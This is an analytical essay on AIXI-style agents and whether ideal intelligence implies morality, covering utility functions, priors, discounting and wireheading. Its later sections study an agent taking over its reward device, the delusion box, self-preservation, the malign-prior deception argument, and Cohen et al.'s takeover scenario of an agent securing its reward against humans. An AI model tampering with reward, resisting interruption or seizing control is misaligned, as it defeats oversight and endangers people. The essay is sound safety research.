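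*Universal agents and utility functions* puts a utility function over histories into AIXI's equation. It compares standard AIXI to someone trying to raise the bars on a screen without knowing what they stand for. But a function over histories still depends only on what the agent has seen and done. Alex Mennen objected in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) that although such a function could penalise actions that look like tampering, the agent would exploit any gap in the penalties.

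Mennen therefore proposed a function $U(q, a_1\ldots a_m)$ that looks at the program $q$ as well as the agent's actions. According to any one hypothesis, the program and the actions together determine everything that happens, whether or not the agent observes it. The only difficulty is that $q$ appears at the far right of AIXI's equation, inside the last sum, while the rewards are outside it. Mennen moves the rewards inside that sum, which changes nothing, and then swaps them for $U$:

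$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U\!T(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1\ldots o_m}U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

(Here $U\!T$ is the universal machine, to keep it apart from the utility function, and each percept is just an observation.)

Suppose an agent can take the box on its left or the box on its right. A 10-bit program puts a diamond on the left and glass on the right, and an 11-bit program does the reverse. The agent's camera will show the same sparkling stone whichever box it takes, so a utility function of percepts alone cannot distinguish the two choices. Mennen's function can give 1 to each combination of program and action in which the agent gets the diamond, and 0 to the rest. The shorter program has two-thirds of the weight, so taking the left box has an expected utility of 2/3 and taking the right box has 1/3. The agent takes the left box,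 though it will never find out whether it got the diamond. It cares about something its senses cannot show it, as a parent may care about what happens to a child after the parent's death.

Bill Hibbard had already suggested something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent learns a model of its environment from its history, and its utility function applies to that model. In earlier designs with such functions, programmers usually wrote the model, so they knew what its variables meant. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares an agent that maximises reward with one that maximises a utility function over states of the environment, by asking whether each would enter a machine that offers wonderful illusions. The agent that maximises reward would enter, and the other would not.

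The main drawback, according to the same paper, is that somebody has to specify the function by hand. Mennen says his $U$ only has to compute everything that happens in a given program and decide how desirable it is. This is easy for two short programs about boxes, because their author knows which number stands for the diamond, but doing it for every possible program means finding the diamonds in calculations that nobody has labelled. Hibbard's later book gives a practical reason for pessimism. He expects future AI systems to learn models too complex for people to understand, and a person who can't understand a model can hardly write a function over its variables.

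### Agents that learn their goal or want only to know

Dewey's other proposal, the value learner, does not need a finished utility function. The designers supply a pool of candidate functions and a rule for how the agent's history bears on which of them is correct. The agent then scores a possible future history $h$ by averaging over the candidates:

$$\text{score}(h)=\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Suppose one candidate gives 1 if a guest gets tea, the other gives 1 if the guest gets coffee, and the agent initially considers them equally likely. Serving tea straight away has an expected score of 0.5. Asking first and then serving what the guest names scores 1 if the answer settles the question, so the agent asks. *Value learners & wireheading* points out that the agent has to judge its plans by the evidence it will have after acting. This doesn't necessarily let the agent switch to an easier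 goal, because the rule $P(U\mid h)$ determines in advance which actions and observations count as evidence, and rewriting a number in the agent's memory need not count.

A value learner matters for the reflection version of the necessity claim because, unlike standard AIXI, it can revise its view of what is worth doing. A defender might hope that any such agent would arrive at the true morality given enough evidence, but what it learns depends on the rule it uses to judge its candidate functions. If the designers count the guest's answer as evidence for the drink the guest names, the agent learns to please its guests. If they count it as evidence for the other drink, an equally clever agent learns to annoy them, and more evidence only makes it surer. The agent can question its candidate functions but not the rule by which it judges them. Designers who knew what counts as evidence for moral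 truth could build a value learner that sought it, but the mathematics doesn't require a value learner to be built that way.

Even a sensible rule for learning a goal can go wrong, because an agent that takes what people want as its evidence may try to change what they want. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that could be motivated to drug people to make its job easier. Hibbard tries to block this with a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another, so that the agent could judge what happens after the drugging by the values people held before it. These designs can also use reward. In value reinforcement learning, which *Avoiding Wireheading* sets out, the agent treats the reward signal as evidence about an unknown true utility function instead of maximising the signal itself.

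Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has no outside guidance. It forms beliefs and plans actions as AIXI does, but its goal is to be surprised, so it prefers histories to which it had given a low probability. In Orseau's "Shannon" version, the surprise of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability. If the agent gives two outcomes probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, their surprises are about 0.58 and 1.58 bits, and the expected surprise is about 0.92 bits. An experiment whose result the agent already knows is worth 0 bits.

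In the toy case, one program rewards helping and the other rewards harming. This agent treats the reward as just another observation. Either action would reveal which program is right, so both are worth 0.92 bits and the agent is indifferent between them. After the first step it has nothing left to learn, so it stays indifferent for the other 99 steps. In a richer world it would keep experimenting, and it would value an experiment that hurt somebody exactly as much as a harmless one that taught it the same amount.

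This agent's goal is written into its equation, not supplied by whoever gives out rewards. The goal concerns only the agent's own beliefs and percepts, and it is plainly not a morality. The agent is therefore a counterexample to the suggestion that ideal intelligence goes only with wanting reward. Yudkowsky's objection does not apply to it, because its goal does not require translating concepts such as diamonds or suffering into the agent's terms.

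### Which utility functions have a best policy

A few working examples don't show that AIXI can have any utility function. Until recently, the literature mostly assumed that it could or treated the question case by case. In their December 2025 paper, Wyeth and Hutter say they appear to be the first to rigorously formulate a general class of utility functions for agents like AIXI and to show how to define optimal policies for them. They regard the proposals of Mennen, Hibbard and Orseau as special cases.

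Their agent receives observations but doesn't have to receive rewards. A utility function $u$ assigns a number to every possible history, including infinite ones, and the agent follows the policy with the highest expected $u$ under the universal prior. Some hypotheses stop producing percepts, so the designer must also assign a utility to histories that end. The definition works only if a best policy exists, which isn't true for every utility function.

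Their example is an agent that can act or wait at each step. If it first acts at step $t$, it gets $1-1/t$, and nothing that happens later matters. Acting at step 2 is worth 0.5, and acting at step 10 is worth 0.9. Acting one step later is always worth more, but waiting forever is worth 0. Every policy is therefore worse than some other policy, so there is no best policy for the agent to follow. Mennen had used almost the same example in 2012 and showed that an agent using his formula would put off acting at every step and end up with nothing.

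The problem arises because two histories can be identical for a very long time and still differ greatly in utility. A history in which the agent acts at step 1,000,000 matches the history of endless waiting for 999,999 steps, yet the first is worth nearly 1 and the second is worth 0. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring $u$ to be continuous. This means that, for any infinite history, the highest and lowest utility among all histories that share its first $n$ steps must both approach its own utility as $n$ grows. Roughly speaking, the distant future may matter, but its total influence has to shrink towards zero. For example, if an agent gets at most 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on, then everything after step 10 adds up to less than a thousandth, and the function is continuous.

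With this condition, Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists. Their proof rests on a property of the space of histories called compactness, and the idea is not hard to follow:

- Start with an endless list of policies whose expected utilities climb towards the highest level that any policy can approach. It isn't yet clear that any policy reaches that level.
- The agent has finitely many possible actions, so infinitely many policies on the list begin with the same one. Keep those and discard the rest.
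- There are finitely many possible percepts too, so infinitely many of the remaining policies agree on how to respond to every possible first percept. Keep those, and go on in the same way for the second step, the third and so on.
- The choices that survive add up to a single policy, which agrees with policies far along the list for as many steps as you like.
- Because $u$ is continuous, policies that agree for long enough have nearly the same expected utility. The expected utility of the surviving policy must therefore equal the level that the list was climbing towards, so no policy can beat it.

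The proof doesn't depend on what the utility function rewards. It would hold for a function that rewards kindness and for the negative of that function (plus a constant, since Wyeth and Hutter's functions don't go below zero). For an agent with a finite lifetime, the condition excludes no utility function, because there are only finitely many histories and so some policy must be optimal.

With an endless lifetime, some familiar goals, including moral ones, fail the condition. Armstrong's duty-based function is an example. A spotless history is worth 1, but however long the agent has behaved well, it could still do wrong at the next step and score 0, so the possible values never converge. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a best policy, though one may still exist. If the agent can always be sure of doing its duty, for instance, then always doing it is best. Armstrong says that the translation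 into utilities always works for an agent "making a finite number of decisions", and that qualification is important here. Designers could also make the function continuous by having a first offence lower the score less the later it comes, though a strict deontologist would be unlikely to accept that a murder matters less because it happens later.

Utility functions with no upper limit also fail. AIXI's prior gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, but a short program can describe an enormous number of paperclips. If infinitely many programs each describe more than $2^{\ell}$ of them, each adds more than 1 to the expected total, and the total is infinite. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) shows that, under some further assumptions, an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined. The usual solution is to bound the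 function. An agent that values $n$ paperclips at $n/(n+1)$ gains 1/2 from the first and about a millionth from the thousandth. A moral theory of maximising total happiness, with no limit on how much there could be, has the same problem and can be fixed in the same way.

Mennen's post also offers a method for utility functions that have no best policy. The agent picks a tiny margin at the start, chooses any policy whose expected utility comes within that margin of the upper limit, and sticks to it. In the waiting example, it could commit to acting at step 1,000 and lose only 0.001. It must not reconsider, because at step 1,000 waiting longer would again be better.

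### From the world to a history

Wyeth and Hutter's theorem repairs the third premise of Armstrong's argument when the agent's goal is a utility function over histories. Such a function might score how often the agent has pressed a button, how varied its observations are or how many blue pixels it sees. Most people who argue about AI and morality have in mind goals about things outside the agent, such as paperclips, diamonds or other people's pain. The theorem applies to these goals only after someone has expressed them by assigning a number to each history.

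For an agent with a finite lifetime, such a translation exists whenever one can write Mennen's function. Take a complete history $h$, find all the programs that agree with it, and average their utilities using their weights:

$$u(h)=\frac{\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)}{\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}}\qquad\text{(over the programs } q \text{ that agree with } h\text{)}$$

In the case of the two boxes, this gives 2/3 to the history in which the agent takes the left box and sees a sparkling stone, and 1/3 to the history in which it takes the right box and sees a sparkling stone. An agent that maximises these numbers makes the same choices as Mennen's agent. A goal about the world and a goal about histories can therefore produce the same behaviour, so Yudkowsky's objection doesn't show that an agent that ranks histories can't act for the sake of diamonds.

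But the translation is only as good as the $U$ that goes into it, and it is not simple, because working out what a history is worth means considering every program that could have produced it. A comment on the forum post *The Problem with AIXI* argues that a utility function restricted to the senses is either wrong or has "a second induction system hidden inside it". The commenter would rather define utility over the agent's model of the world, which leaves "only the hard but philosophically-valid problem" of saying what we want.

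Someone who defends the necessity claim for ideal agents would now have to argue that this problem has a solution for the one true morality and for no other goal. It is hard to see why that would be so, since the moral goal looks, if anything, more difficult to specify than a goal like maximising diamonds. The designer of a diamond maximiser has to identify carbon atoms in an unfamiliar physics, while the designer of a moral agent has to identify people in it, work out which of their states are suffering, and settle what the agent owes them.

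## Value judgements inside the formalism

A designer who has chosen AIXI's reward, or replaced it with a utility function, must still choose a programming language for the agent's hypotheses, a weight for later rewards and a value for futures in which the percepts stop. Every agent modelled on AIXI requires these choices, whatever its goal. Someone who believes that ideal intelligence entails a particular morality might hope to find that morality in these choices.

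### A prior that enforces a policy

The universal prior gives shorter programs more weight, but a program's length depends on the programming language, or formally on the universal Turing machine. This choice hardly matters in pure prediction. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine alters the number of wrong guesses by at most a constant. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee, because a predictor learns the right answer after every guess, while an agent may never learn what would have followed from an action it avoided.

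The main example is the "dogmatic prior", which can be built around any policy that a program can compute, such as always pressing the left button. This prior gives a weight of 1/2 to an environment that behaves as the ordinary universal prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The prior divides a weight of $\varepsilon/2$ among the ordinary hypotheses, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Every computable hypothesis still gets some weight, so the prior still counts as universal.

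Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The threatening environment then starts with 100 times the combined weight of the ordinary hypotheses. As long as the agent obeys, the threatening environment and the ordinary hypotheses make the same predictions, so nothing the agent observes can change that ratio. The agent therefore expects an average reward of less than 0.01 from disobeying, even if the ordinary hypotheses predict the maximum of 1. It expects whatever the ordinary hypotheses predict from obeying, so it disobeys only if that is almost nothing. If they predict 0.3, the agent keeps pressing the left button for as long as that prediction holds, even if the right button would in fact give a reward of 1 every time.

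A designer could use this method to make AIXI keep its promises without ever rewarding it for doing so. But the agent would keep them only because it expects hell if it breaks one, and its final goal would still be reward. The same method could make AIXI break every promise. Leike and Hutter show that for any policy of an agent with a finite lifetime, there is a universal prior under which only that policy is optimal.

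Under an "indifference prior", an agent with a finite lifetime expects the same rewards whatever it does. The prior uses a machine that scrambles the agent's actions, with the first few bits of each program as the key. For every hypothesis on which helping is rewarded, there is then an equally long one on which harming is rewarded just as much. Since all policies tie, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determines the agent's conduct.

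Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so it is hard to dismiss both priors as contrived, even though Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them are unnatural. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the distribution he sought does not exist. Requiring a short translation to some reference machine only moves the choice to the reference machine. It also does little to exclude simple dogmas, because the extra length of the translation depends mainly on the length of the policy's description. A detailed human ethic would add far more length than "always press left", so it is unlikely to be there by accident.

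The result also does not depend on the technical step in the original proof that puts the ordinary prior itself inside the threatening environment. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a version without that step, which pairs each environment with a copy that punishes departures from the policy and gives the copy much more weight.

A designer can reduce the prior's influence by making the agent explore more than it would choose to. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, eventually performs as well as possible on average, whichever machine it uses. To achieve this, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The mathematics does not determine how much danger is worth accepting for the sake of information, so the designer must make that value judgement too.

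### Agents inside the hypotheses

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the prior could let in other beings' aims even if nobody rigged it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out his argument at length, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so a short program can get a good deal of weight even if it simulates an entire universe for billions of years.
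2. Some simple universes will contain agents with preferences. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, takes only a handful of bytes to specify. The post guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough for a universe that gives rise to such agents, including a rule for reading data out of it.
3. Some of these agents discover that their physics is simple. They infer that anyone elsewhere who uses the universal prior is giving weight to their universe, and that they can affect that person's predictions by controlling the part of their world that the program outputs.
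4. They simulate the other person's world and output accurate predictions, so that their program survives. When an important decision comes up, they output a false prediction that serves their own ends.

In AIXI's case, the forecast that a certain action will bring reward could then come from beings who want AIXI to take that action.

The post argues that a program that predicts well and then lies need not be longer than one that simply predicts well, because the agents work out the lie for themselves and it adds no bits to the program. It also argues that agents with opposite aims would not necessarily cancel each other out, because weight falls so steeply with program length that a single simple universe might dominate a given decision. A harder problem is how the agents could find out which part of their world the program outputs, since nothing they observe depends on it.

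Participants in the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* also disagree about computing power. One says the argument requires that understanding the prior well enough to control it take less computing power than using it. Another replies that such differences are common, because algorithms for the same problem vary greatly in efficiency.

This argument is speculative, and its numbers are guesses. If it is right, AIXI's beliefs would favour the aims of whichever beings arise in the simplest universes and choose to interfere. A defender of the necessity claim could suggest that all such beings would have discovered the one true morality, but that applies the reflection version of the claim to these beings instead of AIXI. In any case, they would be deceiving AIXI about what brings reward, which would not change its final goal.

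### How much the future counts

In its simplest form, AIXI's equation weights every reward equally up to the last step of the agent's life and gives no weight to anything after that. Later versions multiply the reward at step $t$ by a discount $\gamma_t$, which sets how much that step counts. The discounts must add up to a finite number.

Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1 at step 1 and a reward of 3 at step 3. An agent with a discount of $2^{-t}$ values the early reward at 1/2 and the late one at 3/8, so it takes the early one. An agent with a discount of $0.9^t$ values them at 0.9 and about 2.19, so it waits. The two agents can agree completely about what will happen, and neither has made a mistake in planning.

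The length of a step also matters. With a discount of $2^{-t}$, next year counts half as much as this one if a step lasts a year. If a step lasts a second, a reward one minute away counts for less than a billionth of a billionth of the same reward now. In simple prediction tasks, an agent with an extremely short horizon even overcomes the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter describe this agent as "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it", because it cares only about its next reward.

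Their definition also allows a discount of zero at any step. A designer could set $\gamma_t$ to zero on every Tuesday and get an agent similar to Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit's man does mind the pain once Tuesday comes, though, and this agent wouldn't. It would still predict and plan as well as any other AIXI. Anyone who finds its indifference irrational has to appeal to a standard that isn't in the equation.

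The mathematics imposes one restriction, which is that an immortal AIXI must discount future rewards to some degree. Without a discount, an agent that lives forever may have no best policy, like the agent in the last section that always gained by waiting one more step. Some people think it wrong to count a benefit for less merely because it comes later, and an immortal AIXI can't in general follow that principle. But the theorems work equally well for a patient agent and an impatient one. The discount applies directly only to the agent's own reward, and it affects other people only if whoever gives the reward has tied it to their welfare.

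### The value of an ending

Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that eventually stop producing percepts. No general procedure can filter them all out, so the probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. They define death as the agent receiving no more percepts and taking no more actions. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. Programmers don't have to specify this value, because death adds nothing to the agent's total reward.

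A small example from Wyeth and Hutter shows how much depends on it. At each step the agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2. The risky action has a 1/2 chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The discount is $2^{-t}$. An agent that always plays safe gets

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 1=1.$$

An agent that always takes the risk is still there to collect its reward at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so it gets

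$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2=\frac{2}{3}.$$

The safe policy is better. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes the safe action's reward to −2 and the risky one's to −1. The difference between the rewards is still 1, and the odds haven't changed. But the safe policy is now worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent prefers the action that is likely to end its existence. This is because the subtraction lowers the value of every step the agent lives through but leaves the value of an ending at 0.

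| Safe and risky rewards | How the agent values an ending | Always safe | Always risky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0 at every later step | 1 | 2/3 |
| −2 and −1 | 0 at every later step | −2 | −1/3 |
| −2 and −1 | −3 at every later step | −2 | −7/3 |
| 1 and 2 | Unknown, so it assumes the lowest reward, 1 | 1 | 4/3 |

The third row confirms the diagnosis. If an ending also loses 3 at every step, the safe policy is better again.

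The last row interprets the missing probability differently. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death. They suggest treating it as ignorance instead, since a program that stops making predictions hasn't predicted the agent's death. The agent can then assume the worst future consistent with what it has seen. Here the lowest possible reward is 1, so the worst future is no worse than playing safe, and the gamble looks attractive without any subtraction. Under this rule, shifting all the rewards wouldn't change the choice. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify such pessimism, so the designer must also choose the agent's attitude to ignorance.

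Martin and colleagues prove that any agent that knows its environment and never receives negative rewards will avoid an action that means certain immediate death, provided that some other action offers it some reward. If its rewards are all negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. In most of reinforcement learning, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how the agent behaves. Here, rating performance from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1 turns an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device, because an agent with negative rewards might destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous.

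AIXI has to learn how risky its environment is. Every step it survives is evidence that it is safe, and it cannot learn from the one event that would prove otherwise, its own death. Its estimate of the risk on the path it actually takes therefore tends to zero, whatever the true risk is. It can still believe that a different action would kill it, since staying away from a cliff gives it no evidence that jumping is safe.

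Martin and colleagues open their paper with Hume's remark that misfortune can make life worse than annihilation. A person might reach that conclusion by reflecting on what life is like, whereas an AIXI-style agent reaches it when its expected rewards fall below a zero point that someone else chose.

### Scoring intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a number. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

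$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

Here $\nu$ ranges over the computable environments, $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$, and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in $\nu$. An agent scores well by earning a lot of reward in many environments, and simpler environments count more.

"Achieving goals" in this formula means collecting reward, so an agent that pursues something else scores badly however capable it is. The lowest score goes to the agent that minimises reward, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* calls this agent AIXI's "twin sister". It needs exactly the same foresight as AIXI, because it would get the highest score if the high and low rewards were swapped.

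In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) let rewards be negative and argue that intelligence can be negative too. If the universal machine has certain symmetries, so that swapping rewards and punishments does not change an environment's weight, the scores are symmetric about zero. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes an agent's dual, which acts as the agent would if it sought punishments and avoided rewards. On a symmetric measure, the dual's score is the negative of the agent's.

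For example, suppose one of the two reward-givers gives a reward of 1 for helping and −1 for harming, the other does the reverse, and the two have equal weight. An agent that learns which giver it faces averages 0 on its first guess and gets 1 at each of the other 99 steps, so it scores 99. Its dual learns just as quickly but uses what it learns to get −1 at each of those steps, so it scores −99. An agent that always helps gets 100 from one giver and −100 from the other, so it scores 0, as does an agent that always harms.

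Alexander and Hutter show that, in general, every agent that ignores its rewards has an intelligence of zero on a symmetric measure. This includes a stone, but also a principled person who does the right thing whatever the reward. A defender of the necessity claim can again object that the measure ignores the quality of an agent's goals, but that is not evidence that every intelligent agent has good goals. Alexander and Hutter also consider using the absolute value of the score. This would rate the learner and its dual as equally intelligent, which seems fairer to the dual, but the principled agent would still score zero.

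The score also depends on the choice of machine, because the prior does. Leike and Hutter give an example with a prior that puts 99.9 per cent of its weight on a world where one opening move leads to heaven and the others lead to hell. A policy's first move then determines whether it scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. They prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a universal prior under which it is almost as intelligent as any policy can be. Someone who wanted intelligence to include morality by definition could pick a prior under which moral conduct scores near the top, but the same could be done for cruelty, and nothing in the formula favours either prior.

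### Building in an ethical bias

Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov tried to put concern for others into a universal agent on purpose. They point out in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* that AIXI can learn a model of the world that includes other agents and their values, but cannot use those values as its own. They propose representing each of the agent's hypotheses as a program for the surroundings plus a separate program, with a supposed history, for each other agent. This makes accurate descriptions of a populated world shorter, and since shorter hypotheses get more weight, the agent finds them sooner. They call this an "ethical bias".

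Experiments in very small simulated worlds tested parts of the idea. In one, an agent in a world of about 50 states temporarily received a "social" penalty of 100 for one harmful action. Then the penalty stopped and the agent's other rewards changed. In three versions of this world, an ordinary learner went back to the harmful action 30, 78 and 60 per cent of the time. An agent that had stored the values it learned earlier, and kept adding them to its reward, did so 2, 9 and 2 per cent of the time, which is about as good as an agent that kept receiving the penalty.

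Another experiment had two agents. The first had to infer the second's preferences without seeing its actions or rewards. It repeated the same action many times and counted how often each state came up, assuming that the second agent would steer towards the states it preferred. When the first agent acted on these estimates as well as on its own reward, the second agent did almost as well as when the first was given the second's rewards. The first agent earned less, which the experimenters considered acceptable.

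These results suggest that a designer can build an agent that takes on someone else's values, at least in a toy world. Taking on those values doesn't make the agent moral, because it would take on a sadist's values by the same method. Potapov and Rodionov avoid this problem by initially assuming that the other agents have perfect values. They leave open what counts as an agent and how to combine the values of agents who disagree. They also ask whether the universe itself might count as an agent, and whether pursuing its goals would be safe.

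The ethical bias is also optional. Setting the number of other agents to zero reduces the representation to ordinary AIXI, with no loss in its ability to predict or plan. An agent like AIXI does need a prior, a discount and a value for an ending, and each can change whom it helps, how long it waits or whether it tries to survive. But the formalism accepts a very wide range of settings for all three, so a defender who wants them to produce a particular morality has to choose the settings with that morality already in mind.

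## Behaviour that AIXI shows under almost any reward

In the toy case, one copy of AIXI ended up helping and the other harming because of what each was rewarded for. Suppose each copy can also take over the device that sends the rewards. Both reward-givers forget one reward in ten, so an obedient agent averages 0.9 per step. Taking over the device takes five steps, which earn nothing, and every later step earns 1. With 100 steps left, an agent expects 90 from obeying and 95 from taking over. This is true for both copies, so both take over the device. After that, neither has a reason to help or harm anyone except to keep control of it.

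AIXI behaves this way whether the reward-giver is kind or cruel, so if it has anything like a morality by nature, this behaviour is probably the best place to look for it.

### Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists

Instrumental convergence is the idea that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because those goals help with a wide range of final goals and situations. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro called such goals "basic drives" and argued that advanced AI systems will tend to improve themselves, to be rational, to preserve their utility functions, to avoid counterfeit utility (fooling their own measure of success), to protect themselves, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" wrongly suggests an inner urge, since people file tax returns to stay out of trouble and we wouldn't say they have a drive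 to do it.

Bostrom has his own list of five, most of which come with exceptions:

- **Self-preservation.** An agent that still exists can keep working on its goal, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself.
- **Keeping its final goal.** An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later. But it might want to become the sort of agent that is motivated by compassion, or find part of its goal too expensive to store.
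- **Better thinking.** This usually helps, but an agent with reliable expert advice may not need it. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a rock to settle on and then digests part of its own brain.
- **Better technology.** This helps if it is worth the cost of developing and learning to use it.
- **Resources.** Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to count them again and again. An agent that arrives late may find that its rivals have already taken everything.

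AIXI's settings produce further exceptions. Martin and colleagues showed that an AIXI whose rewards are all negative prefers to stop existing rather than preserve itself. The agent's horizon also matters. With only 20 steps left, each copy in the example expects a reward of 18 from obeying and 15 from taking over the device, so it obeys.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied a more general version of taking over the reward. Their "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's senses. One part of each action affects the world as usual, and the other is a program that the box applies to whatever the world sends back. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't start out knowing about the box, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to suspect it exists. They compare four agents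 that form beliefs and plan much as AIXI does but have different goals.

The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It may do this before it is sure that the box exists. Let $P$ be its probability that there is a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if there is one and it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$. Not trying is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, on the generous assumption that a world without a box would give full reward. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

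$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If it expects an average reward of 0.5, it needs to be only two-thirds sure.

The goal-seeking agent gets its utility only once, when its observations match the ones that define success, and each step of delay halves the value. If honest work would take ten steps and the box could display the right observations in three, the agent uses the box if $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility from predicting its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to show something trivial. The knowledge-seeking agent gets utility from learning, so it gains nothing from a sequence it wrote itself.

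Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent has something to lose.

| Agent | What it does with the box | What it does once its code can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-seeking | Sets its reward to 1 | Acts like an agent whose only goal is survival |
| Goal-seeking | Shows itself the observations that count as success | Finds a safe state and then uses the box, or pursues its goal in the world |
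| Prediction-seeking | Shows itself something predictable | Acts much like a survival agent, but using the box blinds it to threats |
| Knowledge-seeking | Doesn't use it consistently | Protects itself, but only so that it can go on learning |

The result for the reward-seeker comes from a simplified case in which the only program that can replace the agent's own is a "simpleton" that permanently sets its reward to 0. The agent can always give itself full reward while its code is intact, so getting full reward is the same as surviving. Ring and Orseau present most of their conclusions as informal arguments, not theorems, and expect the result to hold more widely than they show.

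Not every intelligent agent uses the box. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* adds another exception, an agent that applies its utility function to a model of the world. The model has to be accurate, but Hibbard replies that an agent without an accurate one has simpler problems, much as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. All four of Ring and Orseau's agents do have some reason to protect themselves. They mention that a goal-seeker might reach safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It would presumably pick whichever worked best.

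### From testing the signal to securing it

Ring and Orseau give their agents a box. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) explain how AIXI could find an equivalent in the ordinary world. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. If that is true, AIXI will probably come to believe it. If some plan would then let AIXI take over the world and control the key, it would find that plan and carry it out.

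Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne developed this into a general argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and a computer reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The argument has three steps.

*The agent cannot tell what it is being rewarded for.* Its reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera records. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, so good behaviour will never show which is right.

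*It has a reason to test.* The agent can test the camera hypothesis by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box reads 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it gives the hypothesis a probability of only 1 per cent. The agent would lose at most one step's reward, 0.6, by testing. If the hypothesis is right, it can gain 0.4 at each of the other 999 steps, or about 400 in all. The expected gain is 1 per cent of that, about 4, which is more than the possible loss. With ten steps left, the expected gain would be less than 0.04, and the agent might not run the test.

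*It secures the signal.* The test shows that the equipment sets the reward by what the camera sees. The agent can now get full reward for as long as nobody moves the paper, cuts the power or switches off the computer. Every extra precaution makes an interruption slightly less likely, and no other use of its resources would gain it more reward. People might interrupt it, and they use energy and materials that could go into more precautions. In an article carried by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

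The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* defends one by one:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on them rationally.
3. It doesn't start with a large bias against the hypothesis that its reward comes from the physical signal.
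4. A test between the hypotheses is possible and cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in any contest it is possible to win.

AIXI meets the first two by definition, but whether it meets the third depends on its prior. If a dogmatic prior made it expect punishment for touching the camera, it would never run the test. Cohen also accepts that an agent that has only seen chessboards might never consider the physical signal, since "the world is a chessboard" is a much shorter hypothesis than one about a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess. He expects economically useful agents to have a model of the real world, which makes that bias less likely.

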